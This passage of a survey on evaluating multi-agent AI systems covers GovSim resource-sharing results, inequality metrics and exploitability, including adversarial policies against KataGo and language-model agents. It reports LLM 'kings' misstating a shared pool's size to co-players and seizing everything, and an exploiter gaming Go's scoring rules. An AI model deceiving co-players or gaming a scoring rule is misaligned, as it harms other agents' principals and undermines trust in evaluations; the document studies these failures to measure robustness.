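In 2024, Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three settings, 15 runs in all. All five agents in a run used the same model. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, 53.3%, or 8 of 15 runs. The resource lasted in all five of its fishery runs, but in only two of its river runs and one of its pasture runs. With five runs per setting, these rates are rough estimates. Failures were often immediate. In the pasture, eleven models lost all the grass in the first month of every run.

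The mathematics is the same in all three settings, yet GPT-4-turbo made the fish last twelve months in every run and the grass only two months. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents have to think about only one quantity, the fish, and not about how sheep affect grass.

Further tests support the idea that survival depends heavily on working out the limit. The researchers gave the models short problems outside the simulation, including some in which a model had to choose a sustainable harvest without group discussion. Scores on those problems accounted for 92% of the variation in average survival time between models, although no model chose sustainably more than about 30% of the time. Conversation made up for some of this weakness, since the better models overused the resource by 22% more when the agents couldn't talk.

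Survival time also rose by four months on average when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based the sentence on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that most of the gain came from the number in the sentence rather than the moral principle. Agents may therefore keep a resource going longer because they understand the arithmetic better, without caring more about the group.

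The original finding that only the largest models succeed held up in 2025, when Curvo and colleagues gave eight of the original models three fishery runs each and every model sustained or depleted the fish stock as it had before. Silverio et al. then overturned the finding by showing that newer small models could also sustain the resource, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (about 14 billion parameters).

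The wording of the task still strongly affects the result. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish accumulates unless the agents take it out. The underlying structure was the same, but GPT-4o-mini kept the house habitable for all twelve months, after running out of fish in one. They suggest that models, like people, work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

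How agents are told to reason can matter as much as the setting. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without letting the agents communicate. The total catch was 207 when each agent was told to predict what the others would do and respond to that, and 400 when each was told to work out a division of labour from the situation they could all see. The agents had the same information in both versions.

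### Good use of the resource

Some of the groups in the replication by Curvo and colleagues closely matched the invented runs. The GPT-4-turbo agents caught 120 tons each with no inequality, as in run A. The GPT-4o-mini agents caught 20 tons each and depleted the lake in month 1, as in run B. The GPT-4o agents kept the lake from running out of fish for the whole year but caught only about 71 tons each, one ton less than in run F.

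GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o have the same survival time and survival rate in this test, and neither has any over-usage. Only the catch shows that the GPT-4o agents gave up two-fifths of what the lake could have provided. If the resource were computing time or a medical budget, leaving that much unused would be a serious failure for the people who needed it.

A shared resource can last longer while the agents get less from it. When Curvo and colleagues gave GPT-4o its instructions in Japanese, the lake lasted 11 months instead of 12, but the agents caught about 87 tons each instead of 71. In the original study, adding a greedy newcomer to a GPT-4-turbo fishery reduced the average catch without shortening any run.

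This is a reason to be cautious about scores that rely mainly on survival. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's metrics into one number and gives the most weight to survival time, survival rate and low over-usage, and Run F has a perfect result on all three.

### Survival of the agents

Under GovSim's original rules, an agent that catches nothing carries on as before, so only the resource can collapse. In other simulations, the agents can die too. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated societies for 15 days, with identical roles and starting conditions but different models. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the entire population.

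In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) scores the two kinds of survival separately. The study uses the GovSim fishery, but each of the five agents needs 7 tons a month. An agent that catches less draws on its savings and leaves the fishery for good when they run out. In some runs, the agents can also write laws as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, each played five runs under every condition, for a total of 40 per condition.

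The lake's capacity varies by condition. When fish are abundant, the lake can supply 50 tons a month, and the five agents need 35. In the tight condition, capacity shrinks so that the supply over the whole run is just enough to meet their needs. In the fatal condition, the sustainable catch falls to 28 tons, which is too little to feed all five agents.

| Condition | Lake lasts and at least one agent remains | Lake lasts and no agent starves |
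|---|---|---|
| Abundant, no laws | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Abundant, with laws | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Tight, no laws | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Tight, with laws | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Fatal, no laws | 20.0% | 0% |
| Fatal, with laws | 25.0% | 2.5% |

With abundant fish, the ability to make laws raised survival without starvation by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 of 40 runs to 30. The evidence for this gain is moderate, with a p-value of 0.035 before correction for the study's six comparisons and 0.211 after. Under fatal scarcity, one run in 40 succeeded with lawmaking and none did without it, which is not a significant gain.

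Measuring only the resource can miss starvation among the agents, as the gap between the two columns shows. In the abundant fishery without laws, the lake lasted in 29 runs, but at least one agent starved in 8 of them. Under fatal scarcity without laws, the lake lasted in 8 runs, and agents starved in all 8.

Even the stricter score leaves out expulsions, because Rehm does not count an agent as starved if the group votes to expel it. Two changes to the fatal condition each raised survival without starvation to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs). When the models were allowed to reason at length before acting, all eleven successful groups reduced their membership. When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, ten of the eleven kept all five members.

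## Equality: how payoffs are spread across agents

Some of Rehm's groups preserved their lake's fish stock by voting members out. In run C, four of the five agents get nothing even without a vote, and neither total catch nor survival time measures this inequality.

Most researchers measure how unequal payoffs are with the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to national incomes. Perolat and colleagues subtracted it from one to get an equality score. Du and colleagues list three later studies of learning agents that adopted the score, and Piatti and colleagues report it for GovSim.

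### From payoff gaps to a score

The Gini coefficient starts from the average gap between agents' payoffs, taken over all n² ordered pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself. Run C has five agents and so 25 pairs. Eight of these match the agent that caught 600 tons with one of the four that caught nothing, since each pairing counts in both orders. The other 17 have no gap, so the average gap is 8 × 600 ÷ 25 = 192 tons.

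Dividing by the average payoff, 120 tons, gives 1.6. This step makes the result independent of scale, so a group with ten times as much fish, divided in the same proportions, gets the same figure. The Gini coefficient is half of this ratio, as *Norms for Beneficial A.I* (2019) defines it, so run C has a coefficient of 0.8. In one formula:

G = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2n × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ))

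The equality score of run C is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Runs A and B have no gaps, so both have a coefficient of 0 and an equality score of 1.

Run C's 0.2 is the lowest score that five agents can get if no payoff is negative. When one agent takes everything, 2(n − 1) pairs have a gap equal to the total payoff, and the formula reduces to (n − 1)/n. The coefficient therefore cannot exceed 0.5 with two agents, 0.75 with four or 0.8 with five. *Norms for Beneficial A.I* describes a coefficient of 1 as maximal inequality, but only a very large population can approach 1. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which uses a two-player game, correctly treats 0.5 as complete inequality.

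Scores from groups of different sizes are thus hard to compare. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) replaces n in the denominator with n − 1, so that the equality score runs from 0 to 1 for any group size. The change matters most in small groups. One pair of learners in the paper's experiments had an equality score of 0.06, meaning that one agent got almost everything. The usual formula would give the same payoffs 0.53, which looks moderate.

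### Negative payoffs and zero totals

The formula divides by the total payoff, so it fails when agents can lose as well as gain. Suppose two agents trade with their principals' money, and the first gains 30 while the second does progressively worse.

| Payoffs | Total | Gini coefficient | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 30 and −10 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 and −20 | 10 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
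| 30 and −30 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 30 and −40 | −10 | −3.5 | 4.5 |

The equality score falls below zero as the total payoff shrinks. Once the total turns negative, the score jumps far above 1, even though the gap between agents' payoffs is wider than ever.

Negative payoffs can occur in well-known test environments. In the games used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an apple is worth 1 point, while a fine takes 50 points from its target and 1 point from the agent imposing it. An agent that is fined often can easily finish below zero, yet the paper uses the plain formula.

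The total can also be zero without any losses. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, a player that fails to reach its goal scores 0. If both players fail, their payoffs are equal, but the coefficient is zero divided by zero. The tester has to decide beforehand whether to count such a run as perfectly equal or leave it out of the average.

Adding a constant to every payoff would remove the negative numbers without changing a ranking by sums, but it would change the equality score. Payoffs of 10 and 40 have an equality score of 0.70. If the tester credits each agent with 100 tons it already had in storage, the payoffs become 110 and 140 and the score rises to 0.94.

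*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) handles totals near zero by adding up each agent's score over all the games in a condition before computing equality. This gives a stable denominator, but it measures equality over the whole series rather than within each game. If two agents take turns winning everything, each game has an equality score of 0.5 and the series has a score of 1. The series score is appropriate if the principals care only about their final totals, but not if one bad game could ruin them.

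### Equal shares of a ruined resource

Run B has a perfect equality score because all five agents got the same 20 tons from a lake they destroyed in a month. The score doesn't measure how much there was to share.

Groups of real models have also scored high on equality after destroying the resource they shared. In GovSim's 2024 results, groups running on Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, and their equality scores were 91.0% and 90.7%. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 94.4%. Claude 3 Opus sustained the resource in almost half of its runs and caught nearly three times as much as Claude 3 Haiku, but its equality score was only 0.4 percentage points higher.

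GovSim's rules help explain why failed groups score so well on equality. If all five agents ask for the whole lake, GovSim hands out the fish at random, which alone produces an average equality score of about 90%. A score near 91% can therefore reflect the tie-breaking rule rather than concern for fairness among the agents.

Groups that collapse immediately can also differ in equality. Llama-3-8B agents had the same survival time and average catch as Llama-3-70B agents, but their equality score was only 57.3% because some agents in those groups got much less than others. The score adds information here, but it has to appear next to a measure of how much the group obtained.

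### The minimum payoff

A simple alternative is to report what the worst-off agent got:

minimum payoff = the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ

This gives 120 tons for run A, 20 for run B and 0 for run C. Unlike the equality score, it distinguishes runs where all agents do well from runs where all do badly. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that when an unequal distribution does not benefit everyone, those who benefit least should have priority. The corresponding rule, maximin, is to make the minimum as large as possible.

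*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) builds this rule into learning agents called RAWL-E. Groups of four agents gathered berries in a simulated community garden where some plots grew more than others. Agents could eat berries or throw them to a neighbour. A RAWL-E agent received a bonus of 0.4 when it improved the worst-off agent's position, and a penalty of 0.4 when it could have done so but did not.

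Over 2,000 test episodes, the worst-off RAWL-E agent had enough health and berries to live another 10.82 days on average, compared with 7.18 in groups trained without the rule. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.20 to 0.10. The rise in the minimum was expected because the researchers rewarded the agents for raising it. The rise in total well-being, from 51.50 to 59.80, is more informative because it shows that helping the worst-off did not make the group worse off overall. The worst-off agent also ate slightly more berries, but that difference was not statistically significant.

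The minimum ignores every payoff except the lowest. Like the Nash product, it is zero whenever one agent gets nothing, which makes it sensitive to accidents, especially in large groups. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of crashing at the start, the minimum will be zero in about 5% of runs with five agents and 63% of runs with a hundred.

### Atkinson, Theil and Jain

The Atkinson index lets the tester choose how much weight to give to agents with low payoffs. It begins with an equivalent payoff, the amount that would be just as good as the actual distribution if every agent received it. For a chosen number ε above 0 and other than 1, and with m for the average payoff:

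equivalent payoff = [(R₁^(1−ε) + … + Rₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−ε))

Atkinson index = 1 − equivalent payoff ÷ m

With ε = 0.5, run C's equivalent payoff is (√600 ÷ 5)² = 24 tons. The index is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which means that a tester with this ε would give up 80% of the catch to have the rest divided evenly. With ε = 1, the equivalent payoff is the nth root of the product of the payoffs, which is also the nth root of the Nash product with disagreement points of zero. As ε grows, the equivalent payoff approaches the minimum payoff. The index therefore connects several measures that look unrelated. To use it, the tester must state a value judgement by choosing ε, whereas the Gini coefficient leaves that judgement implicit.

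The Theil index adds up each agent's payoff relative to the average, multiplied by the logarithm of the same ratio:

T = [(R₁/m) × ln(R₁/m) + … + (Rₙ/m) × ln(Rₙ/m)] ÷ n

The Theil index is 0 when all payoffs are equal and reaches ln n when one of n agents takes everything, which is about 1.61 for five agents. An agent with a payoff of zero contributes nothing to the index's sum. The index's main advantage is that it splits exactly into inequality between subgroups and inequality within them.

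*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) reports the Jain index alongside the Gini coefficient:

J = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)² ÷ (n × (R₁² + … + Rₙ²))

If k agents share everything equally and the others get nothing, the Jain index is k/n, so run C scores 1/5. The equality score is also k/n here, but the two differ for other distributions. The Jain index stays between 0 and 1 even when some payoffs are negative, although squaring hides whether the agents gained or lost. The Theil index uses logarithms and the Atkinson index uses fractional powers, so neither works with negative payoffs.

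### Welfare adjusted for inequality

Sen proposed a measure that combines the size of the payoffs with their distribution:

adjusted welfare = m × (1 − G)

It gives 120 tons for run A, 24 for run C and 20 for run B. If two agents are drawn at random, with the first put back before the second is drawn, the adjusted welfare is the lower of their two payoffs, averaged over all possible draws. In run C, the lower payoff is above zero only if both draws pick the agent with all the fish, which happens once in 25 times, so the average is 600 ÷ 25 = 24 tons.

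The table compares the measures on these three runs and on a milder case, in which one agent catches 200 tons and the other four catch 100 each. Higher scores are better except on the Atkinson and Theil indices, which measure inequality.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C | One agent 200, four agents 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality score | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Jain index | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
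| Atkinson index, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Theil index | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.05 |
| Minimum payoff (tons) | 120 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Adjusted welfare (tons) | 120 | 20 | 24 | 104 |

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a version of adjusted welfare that uses the total payoff instead of the average. In an apple-picking game called Harvest, one agent sometimes never learned to pick apples. The others then had one less competitor and could harvest sustainably more easily, so the total was very high. To account for this, the researchers dropped these runs from their main results and, as a separate check, multiplied each total by the equality score.

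The multiplication reduces the problem but does not remove it. If one of five agents gets nothing and the other four share equally, the equality score is 0.8. Adjusted welfare still goes up if shutting out the fifth agent raises the total payoff by more than 25%. When one agent of ten is shut out, a rise of just over 11% is enough.

### What should be equal, and among whom

All these formulas can take quantities other than payoffs. Wei and colleagues apply theirs to work. They trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent would prefer to pick apples while the other cleans. The researchers count the steps Lᵢ that each agent spends cleaning and compute what they call the mutual metric:

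M = 1 − (sum of |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2(n − 1) × (L₁ + … + Lₙ))

A value of 0 means that one agent does all the cleaning, and 1 means that both do the same amount.

| Agents trained to value | Equality of payoffs | Equality of work |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 0.34 | 0.0 |
| The pair's average reward | 0.06 | 0.0 |
| Their own reward, with a penalty for unequal rewards | 0.60 | 0.22 |
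| Both agents' rewards and an even split | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Payoffs alone can hide an uneven split of work. The agents in the third row divided the apples fairly evenly, but one of them did most of the cleaning. According to Wei and colleagues, the penalty mainly led the other agent to leave some apples for the cleaner, not to clean more.

An even division of work is not always best. In Hughes and colleagues' five-agent version of Cleanup, successful groups had two agents that cleaned a lot. If those two had shared all the work equally, M would have been only 0.25. Specialisation did go with worse results in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, where pairs trained on the average reward cleaned almost as much as the best pairs but collected 42% less. But the researchers had made each attempt to clean fail half the time, which may have made it harder for one agent to do the job alone. M also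 doesn't measure how much work gets done, so two agents that each clean for one step have a perfect M.

Payoffs may also have to be adjusted for each agent's needs. Suppose two agents fish for households of one and four people. If each agent catches 60 tons, the equality score is 1, but the households have 60 and 15 tons per person, which gives a score of 0.7. If the agents catch 24 and 96 tons, the catches score 0.7 and the amounts per person score 1. Payoffs can be divided by effort in the same way, but the ratio is undefined for an agent that did nothing.

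Equality, like welfare, depends on whether the tester counts agents or principals. If four of the agents in run A belong to one principal and the fifth to another, the principals receive 480 and 120 tons, and the equality score between principals is 0.7.

When a population mixes different models, the Theil index can separate inequality between models from inequality among agents on the same model. Suppose two agents run on one model and two on another, and the four payoffs are 200, 200, 100 and 100. The Theil index is 0.057 regardless of which agent gets which payoff. If both agents on the first model get 200, all the inequality is between the models. If each model has one agent with 200 and one with 100, all the inequality is within the models. Only the first pattern suggests that principals who use the second model are at a disadvantage.

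### Unequal power

GovSim gives every agent the same powers, so inequality there comes from behaviour and luck. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents after three months, the equality score fell from 94.4% to 71.7%. The newcomer's late arrival may explain a small part of that fall. If it caught 10 tons a month like everyone else, it would finish with 90 tons while the others had 120, which would lower the score by about 4 points.

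*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studies games whose rules favour one agent. Four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30 in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. The group can take $60 from a full pool, or $15 per agent, without shrinking it.

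The study adapts a laboratory experiment with human players and compares four versions of the game. In the first, all four agents have equal powers and choose at the same time. In the other three, one agent leads. Eleven models each played every version five times. The table shows how far the average results fell compared with the version without a leader.

| Leader | Powers | Fall in survival rate | Fall in efficiency | Fall in equality |
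|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | Sees what the others took, then chooses, with the same $30 limit | 34.5% | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| King | As the boss, but with no limit | 72.7% | 51.7% | 14.6% |
| King who announces the pool's size | As the king, and can also misstate how much the pool contains before the others choose | 87.3% | 61.4% | 28.6% |

Without a leader, ten of the eleven models sustained the pool in every run. The word "king" alone is unlikely to explain the drop under a leader, because results hardly changed when the study replaced the role names with neutral labels for two of the models.

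Equality fell much less than survival, partly because payoffs can be equal even when they are all low. With a king, GPT-5 groups kept an equality score of 0.95, although the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average and the total payoff was 80% lower. Grok-4.1 groups scored 0.96 with a total payoff 87% lower. When the king could also misstate the pool's size, Grok-4.1's king took everything in the first round, and the equality score was 0.25, the lowest possible for four agents.

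The payoff rule also raises the equality scores. Every agent gets the same quarter of the remaining pool, and adding equal amounts to unequal payoffs shrinks the relative differences between them.

To see who caused the damage, the study adds two measures. The leader extraction rate is the share of the pool that the leader takes after the other three have chosen, averaged over the rounds:

leader extraction rate = average of (leader's take ÷ what the others left)

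Per-capita over-usage is a version of GovSim's over-usage metric that sets each agent's limit at an equal share, one-eighth of the pool. The study reports it separately for leaders and other agents.

Both measures need care, as Llama-3.3-70B's games with a king show. All five games went the same way, and the published figures are enough to reconstruct them. In round 1, the three subordinates took their equal share of $15 each, and the king took $60 of the remaining $75. The $15 left in the pool doubled to $30. In round 2, the subordinates took $9 each, the king took nothing, and the pool collapsed.

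The king took 80% of what was available in the first round and 0% in the second, so the leader extraction rate is a moderate 40%. Over-usage is 50% for both the king and the subordinates, because each exceeded the equal share in one of the two rounds. But the king's single move removed half of the pool, while the subordinates exceeded their share only when almost nothing was left. The equality score is 0.86 for payoffs but 0.80 for the money the agents took.

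A leader that overuses the shared pool doesn't always harm the group. GPT-5's boss took more than its equal share in every round, but the pool survived all five runs and the total payoff was slightly higher than without a boss. With Gemini-3.1-Flash, the subordinates took more than their share in every round, and the pool survived because the king held back.

The last version of the game shows that an equality measure can reveal harm that measures of welfare and sustainability miss. In the six models examined most closely, kings misstated the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds. Survival time and total payoff showed no statistically detectable difference from those under the ordinary king, but the equality score was about 0.10 lower.

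The evidence is limited to groups of four agents that all run the same model. Some models behaved identically in all five runs, so repeating the run added little evidence for those models.

### Whether inequality matters in itself

Woodgate and colleagues note that pursuing total welfare alone can mean treating a minority unfairly for the greater good. Run C is an extreme example, in which even the majority loses out. If the five principals have equal claims to the lake, four of them can object that one received everything for no good reason. On an egalitarian view, they are objecting to having less than another principal, so the complaint would still have some force if the lake were so rich that even the worst-off principal had plenty.

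Someone who cares only about the worst-off can also prefer run A to run C, since the minimum is 120 tons instead of 0. A better test of the egalitarian view is a case where inequality rises and nobody loses. Suppose that in run B one agent finds 20 extra tons that no other agent could have reached, so the payoffs become 20, 20, 20, 20 and 40. The total is higher and the minimum is unchanged, but the equality score drops from 1 to 0.87. Destroying the extra fish would restore a perfect score without helping anybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

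Egalitarians can reasonably answer that equality is one value among several, so the new outcome is worse in one respect but better overall. But then a tester should check what happened to the payoffs before treating a higher equality score as an improvement. Adjusted welfare avoids this problem. It rises from 20 to 20.8 tons in this example, and it can never fall when one agent gains and no other agent loses, because it averages the lower payoff across pairs of agents.

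Others hold that inequality is bad only because people mind it, in which case it belongs in the payoffs. Hughes and colleagues use a model of this kind from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. An agent's utility is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − β × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

where both averages run over the other n − 1 agents, and an agent that is not ahead counts as zero. The number α represents something like envy, and β something like guilt. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the agent that takes everything in run C has a utility of 450, the other four have −75 each, and the sum is 150 instead of 600. Run A keeps its full 600. A plain sum then ranks A far above C without a separate equality score, but the tester has to find out how much the principals mind being behind or ahead, and whether they would even know what the others received.

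## Exploitability: what a hostile co-player can gain

Welfare, sustainability and equality measure how a group did with the members it had. In run A of the fishery, five agents take 10 tons each every month and score well on all three. They would get the same scores whether they were committed to taking 10 tons no matter what or would take more as soon as one of them did. The difference matters when a co-player joins that cares only about its own catch, which is likely when agents work for different principals.

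Exploitability is how much an opponent playing a best response can gain against a fixed policy or group. To measure it, the tester freezes the policy or group, searches for the opponent that gains the most against it, and records that gain. The idea comes from research on two-player games such as poker, where it has a precise definition.

### Zero-sum games

Every two-player zero-sum game has a value for each player, which is the average payoff that player gets when both play as well as possible. A player that follows an equilibrium policy gets at least this value on average, whoever the opponent is. Other policies can do worse. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define player i's shortfall as

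δᵢ = value of the game for player i − payoff of player i against a best response

NashConv adds up the shortfalls, and exploitability divides the total by the number of players:

NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂

exploitability = NashConv ÷ 2

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always to play paper, which wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25. If both players choose each move at random with equal probability, NashConv and exploitability are zero.

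An equivalent definition also works for larger groups and for games that are not zero-sum. A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. NashConv is the sum of the players' regrets, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Papers use the names "exploitability" and "NashConv" differently. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use both for the sum. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divides the sum by the number of players, as Timbers and colleagues do. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) divides it by twice the range of payoffs, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Two players who always play rock therefore have an exploitability of 2, 1 or 0.5, depending on the paper.

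Exploitability can reveal weaknesses that ordinary matches miss. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, and it lost an average of 0.72 per game to a program that played close to equilibrium. A perfect exploiter would have won about 2.39 per game, slightly more than it would win against an agent that picks its moves at random. The equilibrium program won much less because its policy protects it from losses and doesn't adapt to a weak opponent. Similarly, choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average against an opponent that always plays rock.

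Matches against a fixed set of opponents can also make an agent look too good. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* notes that such matches can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' flaws but are easy to exploit themselves.

### Why mixed-motive games need two numbers

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploiter's gain equals the victim's loss, so one number measures both. In mixed-motive games, the gain and the loss can differ greatly.

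The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The table shows how three policies fare over ten rounds. One of them, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The baseline is self-play, in which both players use the policy under test.

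| Policy under test | Payoff of each player in self-play | Best response | Exploiter's payoff | Victim's payoff | Exploiter's gain | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | Always defect | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 21 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 10 | Always defect | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both score 20 in self-play, so self-play cannot distinguish them. Exploitability can, but used alone it would rank always-defect first, even though two always-defect players earn only half as much as they could. The same problem arises in the fishery, where the scramble for the whole lake in month 1 is a Nash equilibrium and so has zero exploitability, but the group catches only a sixth as much as in run A.

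The length of the game also matters. Over 100 rounds, the best deviation against always-cooperate gains 100 points and the victim loses 200, while against tit-for-tat the gain is still 1 and the loss 2. A player can gain even that one point only by knowing which round is the last. If there is always at least an even chance of another round, nobody can gain by deviating from tit-for-tat.

Both numbers apply to a co-player that wants to maximise its own payoff. A saboteur might accept a lower payoff to do damage. By defecting in every round, it can hold a tit-for-tat player to 9 points instead of 20, although it gets only 12 itself. In a zero-sum game, hurting the opponent and helping oneself are the same thing. A tester worried about sabotage should also report the lowest payoff that any opponent can force on the policy, which is 0 for always-cooperate, 9 for tit-for-tat and 10 for always-defect.

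### Training an exploiter

A computer can find the exact best response in a small game by working through every situation that may arise. In Leduc poker this takes about 30 microseconds. The same calculation is infeasible for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and for agents that negotiate in ordinary language, which have more possible conversations than anyone could list.

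Timbers and colleagues train an exploiter instead. They freeze the tested agent's policy, which makes that agent part of the environment and gives the exploiter an ordinary learning problem with a single learner. They train the exploiter by trial and error, combined with a search through possible moves, and measure how much it wins.

Training an exploiter against an agent gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because the true best response earns at least as much as any policy the training finds. If the exploiter wins 5 points, the agent's exploitability is at least 5 points. If it wins nothing, the agent may be robust or the training may have failed.

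In small games, Timbers and colleagues could check how close the bound was. Against a player that chose its moves at random, their exploiter, a neural network, found 94% of the exploitability in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc poker. The exploiter also learned to beat a chess agent from early in that agent's training, but not later versions. Those versions weren't strong, and without search they lost to the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. The exploiter probably failed against them because it never won a game at the start and so had nothing to learn from.

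An exploiter can also find a flaw in the test. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a Go program, their exploiter learned to exploit the computer scoring rules, which count dead stones that human players would agree to remove. Under human scoring, the program would have won. A tester needs to look at how an attack works before deciding what the exploitability score means for an agent in use.

In games that end in a win or a loss, exploitability also doesn't measure how hard an agent's weaknesses are to find. A strong chess program with one hidden losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training the exploiter needs.

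The method extends to games with more than two players. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) describes an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker and exploiters trained against two frozen copies of it. As the agent's training progressed, the exploiters' average winnings fell from about 1 unit a round to about 0.25, where winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Giving the exploiter a larger network did not raise its winnings, which is some evidence that the bound was close to the agent's true exploitability. But even an exploitability of zero would mean less here than in a two-player game, because an equilibrium policy does not guarantee a minimum payoff when two opponents can change their policies at once.

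Exploiting a language model sometimes takes no training. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. A player can avoid exploitation only by being unpredictable. Foster gave each model the same decision many times, each time in a new conversation. Foster then used half of the answers to find the opponent's best fixed choice and scored that choice on the other half, which keeps chance patterns from inflating the result.

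Even when the models could request random numbers, this simple opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of them: Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Its gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were not distinguishable from zero. Some models worked out the right probabilities but then picked the likelier option anyway. Foster points out that what an opponent learns from one agent could help it exploit others running on the same model. It is not yet known whether the habits carry over from one deployment to another.

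### What followed a successful attack on Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of a learned exploiter. Its target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The exploiter won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones. KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo.

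KataGo had become superhuman on average by playing against itself, but it had rarely encountered the positions that the exploiter steered it into.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The original exploiter won 0% of its games against the defended program. After further training against that program, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, its win rate rose to 92%.

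As another defence, the researchers alternated nine times between training an exploiter and training KataGo to beat it. The final version of KataGo beat all eight earlier exploiters in the series. A new exploiter, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version, won 81% of games against it, although the attack worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

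A test that reused the 2023 exploiter would have put the defended program's exploitability at zero. The tester must retrain the exploiter for each new version of an agent, and should report how much computing power the attack used. Tseng and colleagues use that amount as one of their measures of robustness.

### Trained exploiters against language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) applied the same approach to a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two agents divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sees only its own hand. The agents exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

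Both agents do best over time if they are honest about their hands and let whoever values the coins more take all ten. Each then averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points.

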